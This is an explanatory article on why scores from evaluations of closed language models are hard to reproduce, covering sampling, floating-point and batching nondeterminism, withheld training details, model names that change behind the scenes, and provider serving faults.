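# Reproducing evaluations of closed language models whose design is undisclosed

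## What a closed model is and why its answers are sampled

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text. Evaluators measure what it can do by giving it a fixed set of questions and counting the right answers. Another group should be able to repeat the test and get about the same score, but this is difficult for many of the most capable models. The company that trained the model runs it on its own machines and lets outsiders reach it only over the internet. Every answer involves random draws, and the company publishes little about how it built the model, so an evaluator who repeats a test and gets a different score may be unable to say why.

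Suppose one team puts 500 questions to a model in a single run (one complete pass through the test) and marks 360 of the answers (72%) correct. Three months later, a second team follows the first team's description, sends the same questions to the same model name, and marks 345 (69%) correct. The net difference is 15 questions, but more than 15 results may have changed. For example, the model could have missed 40 questions that it got right in the first run and correctly answered 25 that it had missed.

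Any of several causes, or a combination of them, could explain the two percentages. The random draws may have differed. The provider's computers may have computed slightly different numbers for identical requests. The developer (the company that trains the model and decides what to disclose about it) may have changed the model without renaming it, or changed an instruction or filter that its service applies around the model. The second team may have worded its prompts differently, cut answers off sooner, or used stricter code to extract the final answer from the text. Contamination (test questions or their answers appearing in a model's training data) may have inflated one score or both.

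### Closed and open-weight models

A closed model is one that outsiders can query but whose developer withholds the weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers that training adjusts. The developer usually also withholds the training data and the architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are current examples. With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can download the weights and run the model.

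In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define open-weight models a little more strictly. They require the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model works with), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next unit for any input. They use "closed model" to mean a whole system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure, and returns text. The procedure may contain one or more language models, along with instructions placed ahead of the user's text, web search, and filters that alter or block an answer. The two teams in the example therefore scored the whole system behind the model name, including any filters.

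Downloaded weights would rule out one possible cause in the example, because a copied file stays the same until someone replaces it. But Michaelov and colleagues point out that hardware, software versions and the numerical precision of the calculation can still change an open-weight model's output. Open weights also don't imply open training data. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM, which come with their data and training code, are the most open models that Michaelov and colleagues know of.

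### Endpoints, snapshots and harnesses

An evaluator reaches a closed model through an endpoint, the network address where a provider answers requests for a named model. The same model can have several endpoints. GPT-6 Astra has two for generating text, and according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, only one of them lets the model call tools such as web search. Claude Fable 5.2 is available directly from Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

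Some names point to a snapshot, a dated version of a model that the provider says it will not change. OpenAI accepts both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" as model names. The longer one is a snapshot, and the shorter one is a label that can point to something else later. For GPT-6 Astra the distinction has more or less collapsed: on the model page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the only snapshot listed is "gpt-6-astra", with no date. (In August 2026 two versions of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were in use at once under one name, and in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) only the month of release tells them apart.)

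The harness is the code, prompts, tools and limits on the evaluator's side through which a test reaches the model. Small choices in it can change a score without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for example, warns that the model's hidden reasoning counts towards the limit on output length, so a low limit can end a response before any visible text appears. Most harnesses would mark such a response wrong. The same guide says a request that omits the "effort" setting runs at high effort on Claude Fable 5.2 and at medium effort on Claude Opus 5.5, with no error message.

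Developers also make mistakes when configuring evaluations of their own models. On 3 September, OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the new model's testing and safeguards. On 22 September, OpenAI revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

Repeatability is agreement between scores from runs by the same team with the same set-up within a short time. Reproducibility is agreement between results that different teams, or one team at different times, obtain by following the same description. If the first team had run its test five times in one afternoon and got nearly the same score each time, it would have learned a good deal about repeatability but very little about what a second team would find three months later. In the example, the second team attempted a reproduction,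 but each team ran the test only once. Neither measured repeatability, so nobody can say how surprising a gap of three points is.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model takes in the prompt and any text it has already produced, then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The service then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end or the output reaches its length limit.

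If token *i* has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. *T* is the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens can come next, "Canberra" with a score of 2.0, "Sydney" with 1.5 and "not" with 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 12.87, so the probabilities are about 57%, 35% and 8%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 3 and 0. The exponentials are then 54.6, 20.1 and 1, and the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

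| Next token | Score | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2.0 | 47% | 57% | 72% |
| Sydney | 1.5 | 36% | 35% | 27% |
| not | 0 | 17% | 8% | 1% |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but never their order. "Canberra" is about 1.6 times as likely as "Sydney" at temperature 1, 2.7 times at 0.5, and roughly 150 times at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Providers intend a temperature of zero to produce greedy decoding, which means always choosing the top token. Michaelov and colleagues report that the closed services they looked at offer no fully deterministic generation, even where users can adjust the sampling. Cohere's documentation page *Temperature* states that a setting of 0 will always give the same output, which is therefore too strong as a general rule.

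For a question like the one about Australia, the model's score depends on which answer is sampled. At temperature 1, the model names the right city in more than half of runs and the wrong one in about a third. If the question is asked only once, the test records just one of these outcomes, and the result looks like a direct measure of the model's knowledge.

### How small differences compound

Two runs at temperature 1 would pick the same token after "The capital of Australia is" a little under half the time. Most tokens in ordinary text are far more predictable (the second half of a long word, for example), but even small chances of disagreement add up over a long answer.

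Suppose two runs agree on each token with independent probability 0.99. This requires the model to give its most likely token a probability of about 99.5% at every step, which is a generous assumption. The chance that the two runs match for *n* tokens is $0.99^n$. Over 500 tokens, very roughly a page of text, that chance is 0.0066, or less than 1%. Half of all such pairs have diverged by the 69th token.

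Assuming independence is a simplification. In real text, the uncertainty is concentrated at a few points where the answer could go several ways, and long stretches in between are nearly certain. The calculation also stops at the first disagreement, although what comes after it matters more. Once one run has produced "Sydney" and the other "Canberra", they continue from different texts, because the early word is part of the input to everything that follows.

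However, answers that are worded differently can still get the same mark. Two solutions to an algebra problem can reach the same number by different routes. If the teams in the example compared their transcripts, they would probably find that almost no long answers matched word for word but most of the marks agreed. The marks that change between runs come mainly from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

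### Top-p, seeds and hidden reasoning

Many services trim the list of candidates before the draw. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold *p*, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With *p* at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "Canberra" and "Sydney" have a combined probability of 92%, so "not" is dropped and the other two rise to 62% and 38%. This removes unlikely and often nonsensical continuations, but either city can still be drawn.

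A seed is the starting point for the generator that supplies a computer's "random" numbers. The generator follows a fixed rule, so the same seed gives the same sequence of numbers. Cohere tells its users that consecutive requests with the same seed will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. An update can change the probabilities, which the seed does not control. Suppose a number below 0.574 selects "Canberra", a number from there up to 0.922 selects "Sydney", and the generator returns 0.572. The answer is "Canberra". If an update then lowers the probability of "Canberra" to 0.570, the same seed still gives 0.572, but that number now selects "Sydney".

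Developers train the newest models to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before the visible answer, and they generally don't release this text. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Claude Fable 5. A user can request a summary, but the field is empty by default. The model generates these hidden tokens by the same step-by-step process as the visible ones, so two runs can diverge thousands of tokens before the first word an evaluator can read. Even if two runs agree on each token with probability 0.999, they have a 61% chance of matching over 500 tokens and less than a 1% chance over 5,000.

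Evaluators could reduce randomness in older models by setting a low temperature, but they mostly cannot do this with the strongest current models. OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 family instructs users to remove temperature, top-p and token probabilities from any request unless the reasoning effort is "none", which GPT-6 Astra does not support. Anthropic tells users of Claude Fable 5.2 to leave out temperature and top-p. For the preceding version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset and top-p to be 0.99 or unset.

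The loss of the token probabilities may be the more serious one. An evaluator who had them could see from a single request that "Canberra" stood at 57% and "Sydney" at 35%, but without them has to ask the question many times and count the answers. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has offered full output probabilities since the original GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, a model of the same period. The original GPT-3 is no longer available.

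### What developers withhold

How sampling works is public knowledge, but developers now disclose less about how they built a particular model than they did a few years ago. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper in 2020. The change came with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which gives many exam results but describes the model itself in only a few sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model, the standard architecture for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token on public and licensed data and then adjusted it using human feedback. OpenAI gave no further details about its architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

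The omission extends to one of the graphs, which shows how well OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance at next-token prediction by extrapolating from much smaller training runs. The horizontal axis shows training compute in units that put GPT-4 at exactly 1, so readers can see how the smaller runs compare with GPT-4 but not how much computing any of them took.

OpenAI did not say which of its two reasons, competition and safety, applied to each detail it withheld. Competition could explain nearly all of them, since rivals could use published details without having to work them out themselves. The safety argument, that publishing methods helps more people build dangerous systems, seems stronger for training methods than for a list of data sources. OpenAI planned to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on weighing both considerations against "the scientific value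 of further transparency".

OpenAI continued to disclose little after GPT-4. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes the documentation for later models as scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages. The GPT-6 Astra system card is long, but its section on data and training has only three short paragraphs. In the first, OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The second explains in general terms that reinforcement learning (training by reward) teaches the model to reason before it answers. The third warns that the scores given for older models may come from later versions of those models, and may differ from what OpenAI published at launch. This matters for the invented example because the developer's own score for a model name can change.

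Anthropic also discloses little about how it makes its models. The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights, describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI about the release, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

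European law now requires developers to disclose a little more. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows a form drawn up under the EU's AI Act, on which developers tick broad ranges for the amount of training data. OpenAI ticked the top range for both text (more than 10 trillion tokens) and images (more than a billion). It named one public dataset, Common Crawl, which is a large archive of web pages. It described the other public datasets by category and named no private ones. It also disclosed that the earlier models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, along with unnamed specialised internal and third-party models, had generated some of the training data.

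The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies up to 100 points for what they disclose about their models and practices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable, because the 2025 edition covered a different set of companies, changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. But part of the fall reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI received no points for disclosing the most basic facts, such as a model's size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). These scores predate GPT-6 and the Claude Fable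 models, though the 2026 documents give little reason to expect a big improvement.

Companies that release a model's weights do not necessarily explain how they made the model. The five open-weight developers in the index outscored the eight closed ones overall, but two of the five, Alibaba and DeepSeek, got only 26 and 32 points. IBM got 95. IBM's score counts against the argument that competition explains secrecy, since IBM sells its models too, although one could reply that a company whose models are not at the frontier has less to lose by describing them. Wan and colleagues think that the scores mostly reflect how much priority each company gives to transparency, and they do not expect market forces to increase disclosure on many of the most opaque topics. No company in the index, including IBM, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests on which it reports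 scores.

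## Why answers differ even when random sampling is switched off

Repeated runs of the same prompt often give different answers under greedy decoding, even though it involves no random draws. The outputs should be identical if the weights stay the same and the service always takes the top-scoring token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) published an early measurement of these differences in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on eight multiple-choice tasks, running each task ten times per model at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. On some tasks, the best of the ten runs scored 5 to 15 percentage points above the worst.

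How much this variation matters depends on the task. On a set of logic puzzles, GPT-4o reached the same final answer in all ten runs for 99.6% of the questions, although it worded all ten responses identically for only 37%. On 100 college mathematics questions, it reached the same final answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions and never worded all ten responses identically. Longer responses tended to be less stable.

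Atil and colleagues also report a gap of up to 70% between two composite scores they built from ten runs. One counts a question as right if any run got it right, and the other only if all ten did. For the model Mixtral-8x7B on college mathematics, the composites were 75% and 3%, but the scores of the actual runs were much closer together.

Because other companies hosted the models, Atil and colleagues could only guess why answers differed. But when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs (the chips that do most of a language model's arithmetic) without the usual speed optimisations, the output was the same every time. This suggests that the differences came from how services run the models rather than from the models themselves.

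### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round the result of each addition, so two calculations that are equal on paper can come out different. On an ordinary computer, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1.

Language models usually compute with low-precision numbers. BF16, a common 16-bit format, uses only seven bits for the digits after the leading one, so between 1 and 2 it can store only multiples of 1/128, or about 0.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the order of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 changes the result. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which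 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. FP32, a 32-bit format with 23 bits for the digits, gives the same result in both orders here, though not for every sum.

### How other people's requests change the order

Rounding would not make answers differ if the software always added numbers in the same order, because the same errors would recur every time. But servers process requests in batches, which uses a GPU much more efficiently than handling them one at a time, and the batch size changes as requests arrive and finish. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU, divide the work differently for different batch sizes, which can change the order of addition.

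*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, on a chip with two processors. If the request arrives alone, the kernel gives each processor half of the sum so that neither is idle, and the chip computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). If four requests arrive together, both processors have enough work without splitting any sum, so a single processor adds *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from left to right. The two results may differ in their last digits even though the request is the same.

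A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on which other requests share the batch. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that answers can still differ with batch-invariant kernels, because the serving software selects different kernels for different batch sizes. Two kernels that are each batch-invariant can round the same sum differently.

Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, changed the model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. At that rate, 12 or 13 of the 500 answers in the two-team example would change. Even if every change went from right to wrong, load alone would not explain the full 15-question gap, at least for a similar model and test.

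In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argued that the differences could not be caused mainly by parallel GPU threads finishing in an unpredictable order, which was an earlier explanation. Finishing order affects the order of additions only if a kernel adds each thread's result as it arrives, an operation known as an atomic add. He and colleagues said that a language model's calculation usually contains no atomic adds (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also says that the kernels involved don't use them.

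If that's right, a server that processed exactly the same batch twice would return the same numbers. But the load varies, and no single customer can see or control it. Servers running on other kinds of chip have the same problem, according to He and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues still attribute the changing order to thread scheduling, the older explanation, but their measurements don't depend on it because they changed the batch size and hardware on purpose.

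### From a rounding error to a different answer

Under greedy decoding, a small numerical difference changes the text only if it changes which token is most probable. Yuan and colleagues show a case where this happened between two runs. In one, the model chose "know", which had a probability of 49.75%, over "have" at 43.91%. In the other, it chose "have" at 46.65% over "know" at 46.64%.

Rounding could explain the size of that change. Calculated from the percentages, the gap between the two tokens' scores was about 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so if the scores lay in that range, the smallest possible change to one of them was enough to create or remove the lead.

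Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities varied between runs, whether or not the chosen token changed. They ran exam questions 50 times in batches with other questions, using four open-weight models and four types of GPU. The probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs for about 90% of the candidate tokens, and the variation reached 5% for only about 1%. Nearly all the larger shifts were in tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9.

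The softmax explains this pattern. With only two candidate tokens, the probability of the first depends on the difference *d* between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dd} = p(1-p)$$

The slope *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1. If rounding raises *d* by 0.1, a probability of 50% rises to about 52.5%, but a probability of 99% rises only to 99.1%. Fu and colleagues found that the scores moved by similar amounts whatever the probability, and that the results were much the same across models, model sizes and chips. They conclude that a model whose benchmark score varies more than another's probably writes longer answers or faces more close choices, and is no more prone to rounding errors.

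They also suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities of a single run instead of repeating the run many times. This is sensible for open-weight models, but it can't be done with closed models that no longer return token probabilities.

Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. The results may not conflict, because Fu and colleagues repeated the same question in a batch of fixed size on one GPU, while Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different numbers of GPUs.

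Once one token differs, the text that follows usually differs too. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under a changing load, and compared the first 512 tokens of each answer. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs matched for almost no further tokens before differing again.

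### The Thinking Machines experiment

He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab tested the batch explanation directly. They sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software company's article about the work. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

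Both are correct, so a marker would have scored them the same at that point. When batch-invariant kernels replaced the standard ones, all 1,000 completions were identical. Since the model, prompt and temperature had not changed, this is strong evidence that the batch-dependent kernels caused the differences.

The batch-invariant software was slower. In a separate test on one GPU with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a faster kernel for attention (the operation that relates each token to earlier ones) took 42 seconds.

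### How far scores can move

Yuan and colleagues tested four open-weight models, two of them reasoning models, with greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts (two or four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Results varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. In BF16 precision, its accuracy varied by up to 9% and its answer length by about 9,000 tokens.

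Both figures are standard deviations across the 12 set-ups, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. But this version of the AIME has only 30 questions, each worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9 points is equivalent to less than three questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 (30 questions), BF16 | MATH500 (500 questions), BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
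| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

*Standard deviation of accuracy across 12 set-ups, in percentage points, from Yuan and colleagues.*

MATH500 is a better guide to the invented example because it also has 500 questions. If this cause gave each team's score a standard deviation of about 1 point, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a gap of 3 points would be unusual but quite possible. This effect is bigger than the GSM8K result suggests, partly because Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware and partly because two of their models wrote long chains of reasoning.

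DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers to over 90% of MATH500 questions diverged across the set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The extra precision doesn't change the order of addition, but it makes the rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 doubled memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32.

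They also ran the models with random sampling and found some variation between set-ups in scores averaged over many runs. This is weaker evidence that rounding affects scores, because random sampling alone would produce about as much variation. On the AIME, the standard deviation across set-ups for the same DeepSeek model in BF16 was 1.7 points with 16 runs per set-up and 0.4 points with 64. With 64 runs, FP32 varied more than BF16.

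### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models are divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. This design could make answers less repeatable in two ways. First, a rounding error could change the router's choice when experts score almost equally, so that a token goes to a different expert. Second, some designs limit how many tokens an expert can process from one batch, and any extra tokens go to another expert or to none. Other users' requests in the same batch can then change which calculations are applied to a token, as well as how the results are rounded.

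There is little evidence that mixture-of-experts routing makes answers differ in practice. Mixtral-8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, was often the least stable of the five models that Atil and colleagues tested, but it is only one model and they did not study its routing. The Qwen model in the Thinking Machines experiment is also a mixture of experts, and batch-invariant kernels were enough to make its output repeat exactly, so routing does not necessarily add randomness of its own. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it does in a particular closed model when the developer discloses neither the architecture nor the serving software.

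### Cheaper ways to make servers repeatable

Batch-invariant kernels are slow because they must divide the work the same way for every batch size. Gond and colleagues measured a 24% to 36% drop in throughput (tokens produced per second) in SGLang's deterministic mode. A request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow down the ordinary requests in its batch. In one test, a server produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, because the whole batch then had to use the slow kernels.

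The LLM-42 system generates text with fast kernels and then checks it. After producing a few dozen tokens, the server recalculates them in a block of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens that match, replaces the first one that doesn't, and continues from there. Only requests marked as needing repeatable answers are checked, and most of them pass every check. When one of 11 requests was marked this way, the server still generated 911 tokens per second.

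Zhao and colleagues avoid the check by keeping the batch size constant. Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any position in the batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their method, CoRun, therefore processes each new prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches of exactly 256, filling any empty places with dummy entries. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It works best on a busy server, because most of each batch is padding when only a few requests remain. They tested repeatability on only 32 prompts per model, with up to eight tokens per answer, but they also prove that the method works if the kernels behave as described.

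More recent systems slow the model down even less. Detent, the system built by Xin and colleagues, fixes the choices that the serving software would otherwise make according to the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software. *BlockLock* (2026) reports 5.4% to 6.9% added delay for a method that, like CoRun, fixes the shape of the batch. DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into its own model's software, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports "minimal performance overhead".

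Developers have their own reasons to want repeatable results. In reinforcement learning, one program generates a model's answers and another recalculates their probabilities to update the weights. Xin and colleagues found that with standard software the two programs agreed exactly on between 1% and 48% of tokens, and that the mismatch could make training collapse. Cost is therefore becoming a weaker reason not to offer repeatable answers to customers, or at least to those who run evaluations.

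### What a customer of a closed model can control

Customers who can only send requests can't use any of these methods, because they can't replace the kernels, fix the batch size or find out how busy the server was. Even a provider that adopted CoRun could promise identical answers only while it kept the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model between GPUs. Atil and colleagues found that a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) was more stable than the ordinary one. They suspected this was because no other customers were using it, but they couldn't check.

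Customers usually cannot set a low temperature on the newest models either. OpenAI removed that option with GPT-5. Users who set the temperature to 0.2 were told that the model accepted only the default value of 1, according to an error message one of them posted in the forum thread *GPT-5 models*. Anthropic restricted the settings in stages. In 2025, it let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p but not both. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was rejecting any value other than the default, according to the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*

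| Model | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI tells users to remove the setting |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic tells users to leave it out, and some values return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 5, through OpenRouter | The service ignores the value |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | The service ignores the value |

The last two rows are the most dangerous for evaluators because no error message alerts them to the problem. Google's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* page and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests on to many companies' models, both say that the service ignores custom sampling values. An old harness that sets temperature to 0 would keep running and log a temperature of 0 while the model sampled at some other setting.

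A seed could in principle make up for the loss of temperature zero. Zhao and colleagues got matching answers in their repeatability test at a temperature of 0.6, because the seed fixed the random draws and CoRun fixed the probabilities. A closed service would have to fix both. Google promises only a "best effort" to repeat a response when the seed is the same, and warns on its *Content generation parameters* page that "Deterministic output isn't guaranteed."

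With the strongest closed models, the two teams would probably have been sampling at the default temperature anyway. Random sampling would then cause much more of the variation in their scores than rounding would, and averaging over repeated runs would reduce the variation from both. But averaging can't replace an exact replay. If the service gave repeatable answers, the second team could resend a few of the first team's requests, and a single changed word would prove that something had changed at the provider's end. Without repeatability, a different answer could result from a different model or just from heavier traffic on the service.

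## What can change behind an unchanged model name

Other customers' traffic changes answers only through rounding, but a provider can also change the service while the name in the request stays the same. The provider's software looks up which model the name refers to and may choose among several. It also adds instructions, sets how long the model reasons, calls tools, runs the calculation on whichever machines are free, and filters the result. An evaluator sees almost none of this. Most known changes are ones that providers chose to publish, so we can't infer from them how often unannounced changes happen.

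### Moving names and routers

Providers design some model names to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's "chat-latest", for example, gives programmers the model that ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the first release of "chat-latest" on 5 May 2026 and five new versions by 24 November. The longest gap between versions was about two months, so two teams that tested it three months apart in that period would have tested different models.

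OpenAI also changes the versions behind other names, even when nothing in the name suggests it. On 13 January 2026, it pointed "sora-2", its video model, and several audio model names to versions from December 2025. It listed the older dated names so that users could go back to them. The changelog doesn't always record updates, though. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these models, noted that OpenAI had announced an update to "chatgpt-4o-latest" (an earlier name of the same kind as "chat-latest") without adding a changelog entry. He called the name risky to build on because the model behind it tended to change without warning.

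A router chooses a model separately for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name in ChatGPT covered both a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. A router picked between them based on the kind of conversation and how hard the question seemed, and OpenAI kept retraining it on signals such as users switching models by hand. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had been broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem much less capable. Programmers could request the separate models by name through OpenAI's API, so the router mattered mostly to people who tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT.

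### Instructions, settings, tools and filters

Providers often put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's text. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt of its Grok chatbot on the social network X without authorisation. An edit to one paragraph had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, with no change to the model's weights.

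OpenAI's default reasoning effort, like Anthropic's, has changed from model to model. It was medium for GPT-5, none for GPT-5.1, and medium again for GPT-5.5. Each change came with a new model name, so an evaluator could have found it in the release notes. But anyone who changed only the model name in an old harness that relied on the default would have compared GPT-5 with reasoning to GPT-5.1 without it.

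The software that prepares a model's input can change while the model's name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how the service encoded images for them. It advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. A visual test score from 23 September therefore comes from a version of the service that is no longer available, although both model names are still in use. OpenAI had fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4 in March and told customers that they didn't need to do anything.

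An evaluator's log of the requested settings may not show the settings the service actually used. Until January 2026, OpenAI's service wrongly used high fidelity for image edits with two of its image models, even when the request specified low, so the log would have recorded "low" for edits made at high fidelity.

Tests of agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) also depend on the provider's tools. OpenAI's Agents API uses compaction, which shortens the earlier parts of a long conversation to make room for more. Since 30 October 2026, compaction has run in the background unless the programmer turns that off. Agent tests from September and November would therefore handle compaction differently by default, even with the same model and code. If a model has web search, its answers also depend on which pages the search finds that day.

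Filters can remove an answer after the model has started writing it. GPT-6 Astra came with monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment (behaviour the developer did not intend) while the model works as an agent, and that can stop a conversation for review. Most harnesses would count a stopped conversation as a failure. OpenAI offers a dashboard of requests blocked by its safety systems, so an evaluator can at least check it before attributing missing answers to lack of ability.

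### Anthropic's three serving faults

Providers also replace the hardware and software that run the model. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster and told customers that the weights had not changed. The outputs could still have changed, since different kernels or batch sizes can change an answer even when the weights are the same.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, is the fullest public account of what can go wrong at this stage. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, three overlapping faults in its infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse.

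The first was a routing fault. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share was much smaller for customers who bought the model through Amazon's cloud service, where it peaked at 0.18%, or Google's, where it stayed below 0.0004%. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

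In a 500-question test, 0.8% is four requests, too few to explain a 15-question gap even if the model got all four wrong. At 16%, about 80 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and accuracy on them would have had to fall by about 19 percentage points to produce the whole gap. Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so outsiders can't tell whether a fall that large is realistic.

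The second fault began on 25 August with a configuration error on the TPU servers. The service occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an answer to an English question. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

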